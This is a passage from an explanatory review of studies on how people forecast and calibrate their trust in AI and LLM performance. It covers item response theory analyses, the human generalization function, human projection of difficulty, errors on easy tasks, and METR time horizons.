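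Participants without feedback estimated that the AI had answered 3.0 more questions correctly per set than they had, and that another person had answered only 0.8 more. These differences are not necessarily errors, since an AI system could really be three questions better than the average participant. Participants who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the strong AI about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people, and the weak AI about 0.2 higher. They also gave the weak agents roughly the same scores as themselves, although those agents were about three questions worse than the average participant.

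The size of the overestimate is specific to 2023. An LLM released in 2026 would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so someone who expected it to beat them by three questions might now be about right. But participants kept some of their initial optimism after seeing 16 scores that contradicted it, and better models would not necessarily change that.

### Perceived ability and perceived difficulty

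An estimate of 9 out of 12 might mean that a participant thinks the AI is very capable, or that they think the questions were easy. Kelly and colleagues separated the two with item response theory, a statistical method that researchers in education and psychology use to analyse test results. In its simplest form, agent *i* has an ability *a* and problem set *j* has a difficulty *d*. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

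*θ* = *a* − *d*,  *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*θ*))

When ability equals difficulty, *θ* is 0 and *p* is 0.5. To turn *p* into a score, the researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into 13 equal bins, one for each score from 0 to 12, and added random noise. They then inferred the abilities and difficulties most likely to have produced the scores. The method attributes a participant's high estimates across every set to ability, and a drop on one particular set to difficulty.

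Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to the real scores, participants' estimates of their own scores, and participants' estimates of the other agent's scores. When applied to the estimates of the agent's scores, the equation gives how able a participant believes the agent is and how difficult they believe each set is for it.

For example, a participant who rates their own ability at 0.54, the median, has a *p* of 0.63 on a set of cities questions with difficulty 0, which falls in the bin for 8 out of 12. On average, participants assigned strong agents rated another person's ability on cities 0.79 higher than their own, which would raise *p* in this example to 0.79 and the score to 10. They rated the AI's ability 1.72 higher than their own, which would raise *p* to 0.91 and the score to 11. Across topics, they rated other people 0.38 to 0.83 higher than themselves and the AI 1.19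 to 1.72 higher.

The researchers also tested whether participants used their own experience of a set to judge how difficult the other agent would find it. One version of the equation gave the other agent a different ability but kept the difficulties the participant had perceived. Another version gave the agent its own difficulties too. The first version fitted participants' estimates of other people better. For estimates of AI, the second fitted slightly better when participants had feedback, and the first fitted better when they did not. A simpler comparison also suggests that participants relied on their own experience more when judging people than when judging AI. Participants who thought they had done badly on a set lowered their estimates for other people, but gave an AI about the same score as usual.

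### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

People need to judge a system's ability on each topic to decide which topics to give it. To test whether they do, Kelly and colleagues compared a version of the equation in which each agent has one perceived ability with a version in which it has four, one per topic. They fitted both versions to participants' first 12 sets and tested them on the last four. The four-ability version gave participants' actual estimates of AI scores a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for guessing evenly among the 13 possible scores. The improvement over a single ability is modest, but it suggests that people notice that an AI is better at some topics than others.

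However, the four perceived abilities were much more closely correlated for AI than for people. Participants who thought the AI was good at video games usually thought it was good at art history too, whereas participants found it easier to imagine a person who was good at only one. The correlations between actual abilities were similar for AI and people.

The results for the weak AI show the effect on individual topics. It answered about 30% of the art and cities questions correctly, 52% of the video game questions and 63% of the mathematics questions. Participants' first estimates were on average too low for mathematics and video games. The first round of feedback showed the AI doing worse overall than they had expected, and they then lowered their estimates by a similar amount for all four topics, including the two they had already underestimated. By the fourth round their estimates differed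 more between topics, but still much less than the real scores did. Someone using these estimates would have relied on the AI too much for art and too little for mathematics.

The strong "AI system" was really four programs, one for each topic, and the weak one was three. Kelly and colleagues needed to combine programs to match the accuracy of the people, but this also gave the AI the same strengths and weaknesses as a group of human trivia players. A participant who expected a single program to be about equally good at everything was wrong about this AI, but the experiment can't show whether they would have been wrong about a real one.

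Participants also had little to learn from, because they saw only the AI's total for each set, not its individual answers. They could not have noticed, for instance, that it did badly on capital cities but well on rivers. Seeing the answers isn't always enough to judge an AI's reliability, though. UC Irvine (2025) describes later experiments with 301 people that found a mismatch between how reliable LLM answers seemed and how reliable they were.

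### A public forecasting game

Forecasts for individual questions are closer to what a user needs when deciding whether to hand over a task. *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), an early informal attempt to collect them, is a web page where visitors estimate the probability that GPT-4, as it was at launch, would answer each of various questions correctly. Carlini made it because he suspected that many people who speak confidently about LLMs' abilities don't know what current models can do. The page now carries a warning that it is out of date.

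The game uses log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to the actual outcome. It is a proper scoring rule, so players do best by stating what they believe. Lower scores are better, and a player who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69. One results page from Carlini's site lists other players' average loss on 28 questions. The average was below 0.69 on only two, the capital of France (0.118) and an integration problem (0.558). Across all 28 it was about 1.40, twice what the players would have scored by leaving every answer at 0.5.

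The typical player may still have done no worse than a coin toss, because log loss grows very quickly when someone is confident and wrong. Giving a probability of 0.001 to something that happens produces a loss of 6.9. If 11% of players did that on every question and everyone else answered 0.5, the average would also be about 1.4. The high losses are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of ignorance. Carlini was also looking for questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, so the game was probably harder than forecasting GPT-4's success on ordinary requests. The players chose to test themselves and may not resemble the public.

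### Forecasting, observing and revising

Vafa and colleagues ran a much larger survey to find out how people generalise from one answer to another. Respondents gave a forecast for one question and could revise it after seeing the LLM's response to another. If *x* is the question that the forecast concerns, *x′* is the one whose answer the respondent sees, and *f* is the LLM, the change in belief is:

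Δ = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

Here *b*(*x* | *f*) is the first forecast and *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) is the revised one. Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that produces the revised forecast.

The questions came from 57 tasks in MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test, and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that researchers chose because LLMs did poorly on them. After leaving out very long questions and tasks that people would struggle to understand, the researchers had 16,347 questions. They recruited respondents through Prolific, an online survey platform, and paid each one $2.50 for 15 pairs of questions, which took 12 minutes on average. The researchers told respondents only that the system was a large language model, and did not score the forecasts because they were not about a particular LLM.

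In the pilot, no respondent revised their estimate for most pairs. The main reason is that two questions drawn at random from 79 tasks usually have little to do with each other. Someone who sees an LLM answer a question about a television sitcom learns little about whether it can do arithmetic. Even a related question may be uninformative if the respondent already expected the LLM to answer it correctly. Some respondents may also have left their estimate unchanged because revising it took effort and earned them nothing. The survey can't distinguish these respondents from those who thought the new evidence was irrelevant.

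Random pairs would have wasted most of the budget, so the researchers looked for pairs that were more likely to change beliefs. They divided the survey into seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change a belief, and they drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top 10% of its predictions. This produced 18,480 examples. A final stage added 492 pairs for testing, bringing the total to 18,972. At least eight respondents judged each test pair, and the majority decided whether it counted as a change.

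### Predicting which answers change people's minds

The final version of BERT took as input both questions and whether the LLM had answered the observed one correctly, and predicted whether people would revise their forecast. It separated the test pairs that changed beliefs from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.81. A formula that used only whether the observed answer was right reached 0.60, and one that also used whether the two questions came from the same task reached 0.69. People's revisions therefore follow patterns in the wording and subject of the questions that a program can learn.

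The 0.81 measures how well a program predicts people, not how well people predict LLMs. It is probably higher than BERT would achieve on ordinary pairs, because the researchers drew two-thirds of the test pairs from the top 1% of an earlier version's predictions and the rest from the bottom 1%, which should be the easiest pairs to tell apart. Even so, only 43% of the test pairs changed beliefs, so at least a third of the pairs from the top 1% did not.

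Vafa and colleagues also note that BERT did better than larger and newer models, and suggest that some of the relevant information may disappear as models grow. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because Llama-2 13B, which they trained on the same data, scored 0.79, and with 492 test pairs its gap of about 0.02 from BERT could easily be chance. GPT-4 scored 0.64, but it was given ten examples and was not trained on the other 18,000.

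Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. When the researchers applied BERT to 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 46% if the observed answer was wrong and 32% if it was right. For example, seeing an LLM correctly answer a simple question about colour was unlikely to affect forecasts for a complex chemistry question, though a wrong answer was more likely to affect them. One respondent explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

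This difference could look like an excessive reaction to mistakes, but a perfectly consistent forecaster would show it too. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that an LLM is strong and a 20% chance that it is weak. A strong one would get the colour question right 99% of the time and the chemistry question 70% of the time. A weak one would get them right 70% and 10% of the time. Before seeing anything, the forecast for the chemistry question is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

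| Answer to the colour question | Chance that the LLM is strong | Forecast for the chemistry question |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet seen | 80% | 0.58 |
| Right | 85% | 0.61 |
| Wrong | 12% | 0.17 |

A right answer raises the forecast by 3 points and a wrong one lowers it by 41. These changes balance out on average because this person expects a right answer 93% of the time. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten would report 60% both before and after a right answer, so the survey would record no change. A forecaster who expects success should therefore revise sharply after a wrong answer but rarely after a right one. If respondents had expected the LLM to fail, they would have learned more from right answers.

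Vafa and colleagues also tested how good people's revisions were, in a small additional experiment with two tasks, high school chemistry and logic puzzles. They told respondents that some of the answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which were which. They then sorted 585 revised forecasts into three groups: below 30%, between 30% and 70%, and above 70%. When the answers came from people, the share of correct answers rose with the forecasts. The relationship was less clear for LLMs.

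*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises this result by saying that people predict other people well and LLMs poorly. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the human answers came from only 15 people and covered two tasks. Respondents didn't know what kind of agent they were judging, so mistaken beliefs about AI can't explain why their forecasts were worse for LLMs. The more likely reason is that people generalise in ways that suit other people, and the LLMs' abilities followed a different pattern.

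In two examples from the main survey, respondents who saw Llama-2 70B answer one question correctly became more confident that it would answer a second one correctly, but it failed. In the first example, the model worked out where one football player ended up after a series of position swaps, then failed on an almost identical problem about a different player. In the second, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong.

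### How a better model can do worse in use

Such mistakes matter because people choose what to ask. Vafa and colleagues say that one model dominates another if it correctly answers every question the other answers correctly. On any fixed set of questions, the dominant model must score at least as well. But if users choose questions based on what they believe each model can do, they ask the two models different questions, and the dominant model can score lower.

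In the earlier example, one model can do only arithmetic, and a better one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. There are 100 questions of each kind. A user who trusts the first model only with arithmetic gets 100 answers, all of them right. A user who trusts the second with all three kinds gets 300 answers, of which 200 (67%) are right.

The two users can also be compared by how many right answers they have, and the second has twice as many. If each right answer gains 1 unit and each wrong one loses *l* units, the first user gains 100 and the second gains 200 − 100*l*. The better model is worse in use only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If *l* is 9, the second user loses 700. If that user knew about the gap in single-variable calculus, they would gain 200, again more than the first user.

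Vafa and colleagues also prove a general version. Suppose one model dominates another, the better model gets at least one question wrong, and the worse model gets at least one right. Then some pattern of use reverses their order. In the proof, users give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right. Real users are unlikely to choose so badly, and how often reversals happen in practice depends on what people believe.

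### Does the reversal appear in the data?

To measure this, Vafa and colleagues compared people's revised forecasts with the results of eight LLMs. For a question with forecast *b*, where *y* is 1 if the LLM answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, the score is:

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Forecasts score higher if they are confident when the LLM is right and doubtful when it is wrong, and the LLM's wrong answers count *α* times as much as its right ones. The researchers averaged the scores over pairs of questions and divided by the average of *y* + *α*(1 − *y*), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each value of *α* corresponds to a user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses *α* from a wrong one. As described earlier, this user hands a question to the LLM when their forecast is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). That threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99.

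The results for four of the eight LLMs were:

| LLM | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but the lowest at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored highest. The reversal therefore applies only to very cautious users. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, leading people to use them for questions the models can't answer.

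The formula shows what the 99% column measures. Let *q* be the LLM's accuracy, *B* the average forecast on questions it gets right, and *D* the average doubt (one minus the forecast) on questions it gets wrong. The score is then:

[*qB* + *α*(1 − *q*)*D*] / [*q* + *α*(1 − *q*)]

This is a weighted average of *B* and *D*. As *α* grows, the weight shifts to *D*. For an LLM with 80% accuracy, *D* has 20% of the weight at the 50% threshold and 96% at the 99% threshold. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people gave it, on average, roughly a 62% chance of success on the questions it got wrong. For Alpaca, which scored 0.392, the figure is about 61%.

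A difference of about one percentage point is small, and the table gives no margins of error. The researchers estimated each score from 500 pairs of questions. If GPT-4 got a quarter of those questions wrong, its *D* would depend on about 125 forecasts. If those forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error would be about 0.013, the same as the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca.

A larger gap would still be hard to interpret, because a weaker model can score higher even when nobody is overconfident. Suppose people know only how accurate each LLM is overall, so they give every question a forecast of 0.8 for an LLM that is right 80% of the time and 0.4 for one that is right 40% of the time. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated. At the 50% threshold, the stronger LLM scores 0.68 and the weaker one 0.52, but at the 99% threshold, the stronger one scores 0.22 and the weaker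 one 0.60. This reversal is much bigger than the one in the survey, yet it comes entirely from people correctly expecting more of the better LLM.

These hypothetical forecasts would also cause no harm. A user who relies on an LLM only when at least 99% sure it will be right would not use either LLM, since 0.8 and 0.4 are both far too low. The score gives partial credit to every forecast, but the user's decision depends only on whether the forecast meets the threshold. A more direct test would count how many questions each LLM got wrong among those people were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly.

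The published scores also don't fall as the formula predicts. Alpaca's score drops by 0.069 between the 50% and 90% thresholds and by 0.005 between 90% and 99%, so the first drop is about 14 times the second. If the forecasts and results are the same at every threshold, the ratio can be at most 8.8, and rounding is too small to explain the difference. The researchers may have drawn new questions for each column, or used values of *α* other than those the labels imply.

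They repeated the analysis with a weighted version of log loss and describe the results as similar. GPT-4 again went from best at 50% to worst at 99%, but this time it was still the best at 95%. This doesn't remove the main problem, because when *α* is large, weighted log loss also depends almost entirely on the questions the LLM got wrong.

The forecasts in these calculations were estimates, because respondents had not judged every pair. The researchers used BERT to predict whether a belief would change. If it predicted no change, they kept the original forecast; otherwise they moved the forecast towards the average that respondents reported after seeing a right or a wrong answer. Respondents never knew which LLM they were judging, so GPT-4 and Alpaca differ in the calculation only in which questions each got right. Someone who knew they were using GPT-4 might have started out more confident.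 They would also normally have seen more than one of its answers, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how people combine several.

The argument that a better model can do worse in use is therefore sound, but the survey is weak evidence that GPT-4 did worse. The survey's findings about when people change their minds are stronger, because respondents reported those changes directly.

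### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Neither survey appears to have a published replication with LLMs from 2025 or 2026. Anthis and colleagues asked participants to guess whether an AI tool would succeed at each of ten diagrams and paid them 10 cents for every correct guess, but this was mainly to keep them engaged. The closest recent study is *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which looked at what happens when people see more than one answer and then move to a different kind of task.

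The study's 240 participants used what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three tasks: finding grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did the tasks in varying orders, with ten trials each. On every trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

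Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in their final estimate on one task went with an additional 3 to 4 points in their first estimate on the next. Someone who finished the picture task believing the AI was right 90% of the time would therefore start the next task with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task at 40%. This resembles the correlated abilities that Kelly and colleagues found, although it concerns different kinds of work as well as different topics.

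Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational for people to reset their expectations completely between tasks. This is right for their scripted assistant, whose accuracy on grammar was unrelated to its accuracy on pictures, but less clearly right for a real LLM. Stronger models tend to be better at many things, so a person who has seen a model do well at one task has some reason to expect more of it at another. The experiment shows that people generalise across tasks, but not whether they do so more than the performance of real systems would justify.

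Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but by too little. The researchers had asked them beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. They used the replies to calculate how many earlier answers each person's estimate was equivalent to. For example, a person who starts at 60% and would move to about 64% after one right answer is treating their estimate as if it rested on ten earlier answers, six of them right, because one more right answer makes seven out of eleven. Actual revisions were about half the size this calculation implied, so this person would typically have moved only to about 62%.

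## Comparing what people find hard with what the system gets wrong

Someone who has barely used an AI system can still judge how hard a task would be for a person. If the system tends to fail where people struggle, that judgement also helps predict whether the system will succeed. Researchers can test how well it would do so without asking anyone to forecast the system's performance. They measure how hard people find each task in a set, run the system on the same tasks, and calculate how well human-rated difficulty predicts the system's errors.

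### Ways to measure agreement

Suppose two systems each attempt 125 tasks, with 25 at each of five levels of human-rated difficulty. Both get 100 tasks right, but their failures fall in different places:

| Human-rated difficulty | Sharp system | Gradual system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25 right (100%) | 22 right (88%) |
| 2 | 25 right (100%) | 21 right (84%) |
| 3 | 25 right (100%) | 20 right (80%) |
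| 4 | 15 right (60%) | 19 right (76%) |
| 5 (hardest) | 10 right (40%) | 18 right (72%) |

A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The gradual system's success rate falls at every step in difficulty, so its correlation with difficulty is −1. The sharp system's correlation is weaker, at −0.89, because its success rates on the three easiest levels are tied. Yet ranking individual tasks by difficulty predicts the sharp system's failures much better, with an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.60 for the gradual system. Averaging within levels hides the variation between tasks, so the correlation across levels can be perfect even when difficulty is a poor predictor of success on individual tasks.

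Logistic regression fits a curve to the individual results instead. If *d* is difficulty and *p* is the probability of success, the curve is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *bd*

The slope *b* measures how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get harder. It is about 1.8 for the sharp system, so each extra level of difficulty divides the odds by six. For the gradual system it is about 0.25, so each extra level divides the odds by 1.3.

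A user deciding which tasks to hand over may care most about whether there is a level of difficulty below which the system almost never fails. The sharp system appears to have one, since it made no mistakes on the 75 tasks in levels 1 to 3, but the gradual system does not. Confirming such a level takes a lot of data. Seventy-five successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 4%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%.

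### Ratings, error rates and completion times

The result also depends on how researchers measure human difficulty. They can ask people how hard a task looks, count how many people fail it, or time how long it takes. These measures can rank the same tasks differently. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. The puzzle looks easy and takes seconds, but has a high error rate. Adding up 200 prices by hand takes far longer, but most careful people would get it right.

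Each measure also has its own distortions. Error rates depend on who takes the test, and on a multiple-choice question with four options, someone guessing will be right a quarter of the time. Completion times depend on expertise and are hard to interpret when people give up. Ratings may not match performance, but they are closest to the information a user has when deciding whether to give the system a task.

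Researchers can also measure how difficult a case is for the AI, not just whether the AI gets it right. Spitzer and colleagues proposed an experiment to compare how difficult individual cases are for people and for an AI, using confidence and pointwise V-information (PVI), a measure of how much an input helps a particular model reach the right answer.

### School mathematics and ChatGPT

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) tested whether an AI system tended to get wrong the questions people found hard, and whether people assumed that it did. Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, and defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. On average, about 41 online participants answered each question. Difficulty ranged from 0% to 92%, with an average of 30%.

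The August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answered 82% of the questions correctly, and its success rate was around 80% from the easiest questions to the hardest. Difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results. The correlation was about −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.05, so a weak relationship remains possible.

In December 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to forecast ChatGPT's success and another 222 to forecast that of a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten questions and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had answered each one correctly. Each forecast could win them 10 cents, and a better score under a version of the Brier score raised their chance of winning.

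The average forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly its true accuracy. But participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when its accuracy was around 80% on both. These errors add only about 0.01 and 0.02 to the Brier score. They matter more to someone who uses ChatGPT only when they think its chance of being right is high enough. If their cutoff were 75%, they would give it the easy questions and answer the hard ones themselves, although ChatGPT was about equally likely to get either kind wrong.

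For each extra point of difficulty, forecasts fell by 0.32 percentage points for ChatGPT and 0.65 for people. The true figure for people is 1 by definition, so participants relied on difficulty too little when judging people. They relied on it too much when judging ChatGPT. Among the most optimistic tenth of those judging people, forecasts fell by 0.35 points, almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have treated ChatGPT much like a person who was very good at mathematics. The smaller fall for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that they thought difficulty mattered less to it.

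Many people were also too sure of ChatGPT, since 43% of the forecasts for it were exactly 100%. Participants solved each question just before forecasting, which may have strengthened the effect of difficulty by drawing their attention to it.

### Why an easy mistake does so much damage

Dreyfuss and Raux call this reliance on human difficulty "human projection". They describe it with a simple formula:

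perceived AI difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × true AI difficulty

Here *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that people make a first guess from human difficulty, then adjust it using unreliable information about the AI. The less reliable the information, the larger *λ* should be. Projection can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance, and they decline to call it a bias.

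Their account also covers how people learn about ability. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy question (20% against 1%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%). Failing an easy question is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Succeeding on a hard question is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding on an easy one, because the strong student is three times as likely as the weak one to get a hard question right, but only about 1.2 times as likely to get an easy one right.

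A student's mistake on an easy question is stronger evidence of weakness than a mistake on a hard one, but this need not hold for an AI system. Suppose a strong system fails 10% of questions and a weak one fails 40%, regardless of how hard people find the questions. The weak system is then four times as likely to fail any given question, easy or hard. Someone who sees the strong system fail an easy question and judges it as they would a student will underestimate how well it does on other questions.

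To test whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants forecast success on a difficult question, showed them one success or failure on a different question, and asked for a revised forecast. The second question came from either the easiest tenth of the set or the hardest. After seeing ChatGPT succeed, participants raised their forecasts by about 13 points more if the question had been hard. After seeing it fail, they lowered them by about 5 points more if the question had been easy. (Both figures multiply the measured slopes, 0.164 and 0.076, by the difference in difficulty between the hard and easy questions.)

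The evidence is therefore weaker for failures than for successes. The 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference after a failure runs from about 1 to 9 points. The 13-point difference after a success has another possible explanation. Participants were forecasting performance on a hard question, so a success on another hard question may have seemed more relevant because the two were alike. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this similarity would strengthen the effect of difficulty after a success and weaken it after a failure, which fits the results.

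### Choosing between people and AI

People who learn only about a system's general ability may struggle to use it selectively. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under complete projection, someone who keeps learning from results will never settle on using an AI for just one of two kinds of task. Once the AI does better than people on one kind, the user concludes that it has more ability and so expects it to do better on the other kind too.

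They tested a version of this prediction in August 2024. People had correctly answered 78% of the problems in a set labelled blue and 23% of those in a harder set labelled green. The AI answered 66% of each set correctly. Participants made 60 practice decisions, half on each colour, choosing a person or the AI each time and seeing whether their choice succeeded. They then chose who would answer ten more problems of each colour. The best choice was people for blue and the AI for green, which gives an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI on everything and 10.1 for using people on everything.

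In one group, 59 participants saw the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Another 58 saw the same AI as a "black box", which the instructions described without humanizing language. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was also less common in the Morgan group, at 55% compared with 73%.

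The 34% does not directly measure projection. A participant who gave half of the blue practice problems to people and half to the AI would see the AI do at least as well about 30% of the time by chance. Choosing the AI for everything would then be reasonable, and it led to only 1.2 fewer right answers on average. The gap between the groups is better evidence, because both faced the same problems. But the black-box description also lowered people's overall expectations of the AI, which could reduce its use without changing how they generalised. The gap remained when Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for participants' initial expectations. By the end, black-box participants' beliefs about the AI's success on the two colours were uncorrelated, which also supports Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation.

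The improvement in choices is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, those given the black-box description were also less likely to use the AI for everything, but they didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many people had misjudged which problems were harder, so they ran the smaller sample with the labels "grade school" and "high school". The description may therefore help only when people already know how the tasks differ.

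### Mistakes that no person would make

Besides difficulty, people may judge an AI's mistakes by whether a person could have made them. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have misunderstood the question and given the first.

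The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers. Parents had judged one misunderstanding in each pair to be much more reasonable than the other. In the main experiment, 905 parents or expectant parents saw three useful answers and then two useless ones. Half the participants saw the more reasonable useless answers, and the rest saw the less reasonable ones.

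Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of those who saw unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on beliefs.

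All the participants judged the same chatbot, so the difference between the groups could not reflect a difference in its quality. Neither group was necessarily irrational, since someone who knows nothing about how a chatbot works might reasonably take a bizarre answer as a sign of deeper problems. The experiment measured beliefs about Dewey's overall accuracy, not whether participants could tell which questions it would misunderstand.

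### Errors on easy tasks

ChatGPT's flat results on school mathematics are not typical of language models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting text. For most tasks, the researchers estimated difficulty from a measurable feature, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert that feature to a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom respondents expected to fail.

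Success fell as human difficulty rose for almost every model and task. The two studies covered very different ranges of difficulty, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux. Zhou and colleagues included sums from one digit to 100 digits, while the TIMSS questions stayed within school mathematics. Difficulty can predict success over a wide range and still be of little use among the tasks a particular user has. Zhou and colleagues also calculated their correlations from success rates in 30 groups of tasks. As with the gradual system, this grouping can make difficulty look more informative about single tasks than it is.

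They therefore used another measure, called generality, which is highest when a model succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails on everything beyond it. By this measure, the newer models had not improved. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard tasks, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the lowest difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

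The paper's evidence on easy tasks mostly shows that accuracy failed to improve, not that it fell. Commentary sometimes went further. In a reaction for Science Media Centre Spain, Andreas Kaltenbrunner summarised the paper as finding that larger and more extensively trained models become less reliable on simpler questions. Models did behave worse when they lacked a correct answer. Older models often produced no usable answer, which at least alerted the user, whereas newer ones usually gave a plausible wrong one.

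"Easy" sometimes meant only the easiest tasks in a set, which could still be hard for people. All three of the paper's example city questions have difficulty scores above 90, including one about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto. Most people would not consider such questions simple, so the results for addition and anagrams are a fairer test of whether models make mistakes that people wouldn't expect.

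In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers. People caught mistakes well enough to rely on the models only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. On harder tasks, people recognised that the questions were difficult but still often accepted wrong answers.

These models are now obsolete. In a supplement, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models from 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the examples were hand-picked, they show that the problems still occurred but not how often. The rates from 2023 are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but the test for an error-free region can be used on any model.

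### Experts' ratings of scientific questions

Experts' sense of difficulty can be useful even in fields where they often get the answer wrong. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen the results in training. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts in the relevant fields were right about 20% of the time.

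The models and the experts rated each question from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for feasibility, meaning whether someone could work out the result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever feasibility rating they gave. But Sehwag and colleagues found that the models did better on questions the experts rated as easier or more feasible. The experts' ratings were therefore a better guide to the models' errors than the models' own ratings, even though the experts were rating the questions and not the models.

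Part of this agreement may come from questions that nobody could answer. If an outcome depends on facts missing from the description, experts will call the prediction infeasible and a model will usually get it wrong, even if the two reason in completely different ways. Question format could also contribute, because models generally did worse when they had to give a number than when they could choose from a list, and experts may also have rated numerical questions as harder.

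An overseer who relied on the ratings would also have few questions to hand over. The experts were right about 20% of the time overall, so if their accuracy was at least 5% at every feasibility level, at most about a fifth of the questions can have had the highest rating.

### Completion time as a predictor

For longer tasks, such as writing software, researchers often measure difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed experts on tasks from two existing collections and on 66 new, shorter tasks. They estimated each AI model's "50% time horizon", which is how long experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon for OpenAI's o3 was about 110 minutes.

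METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, now publishes updated estimates of their time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which fits a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success on a task from the time humans take to complete it. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which the same curve crosses 80%.

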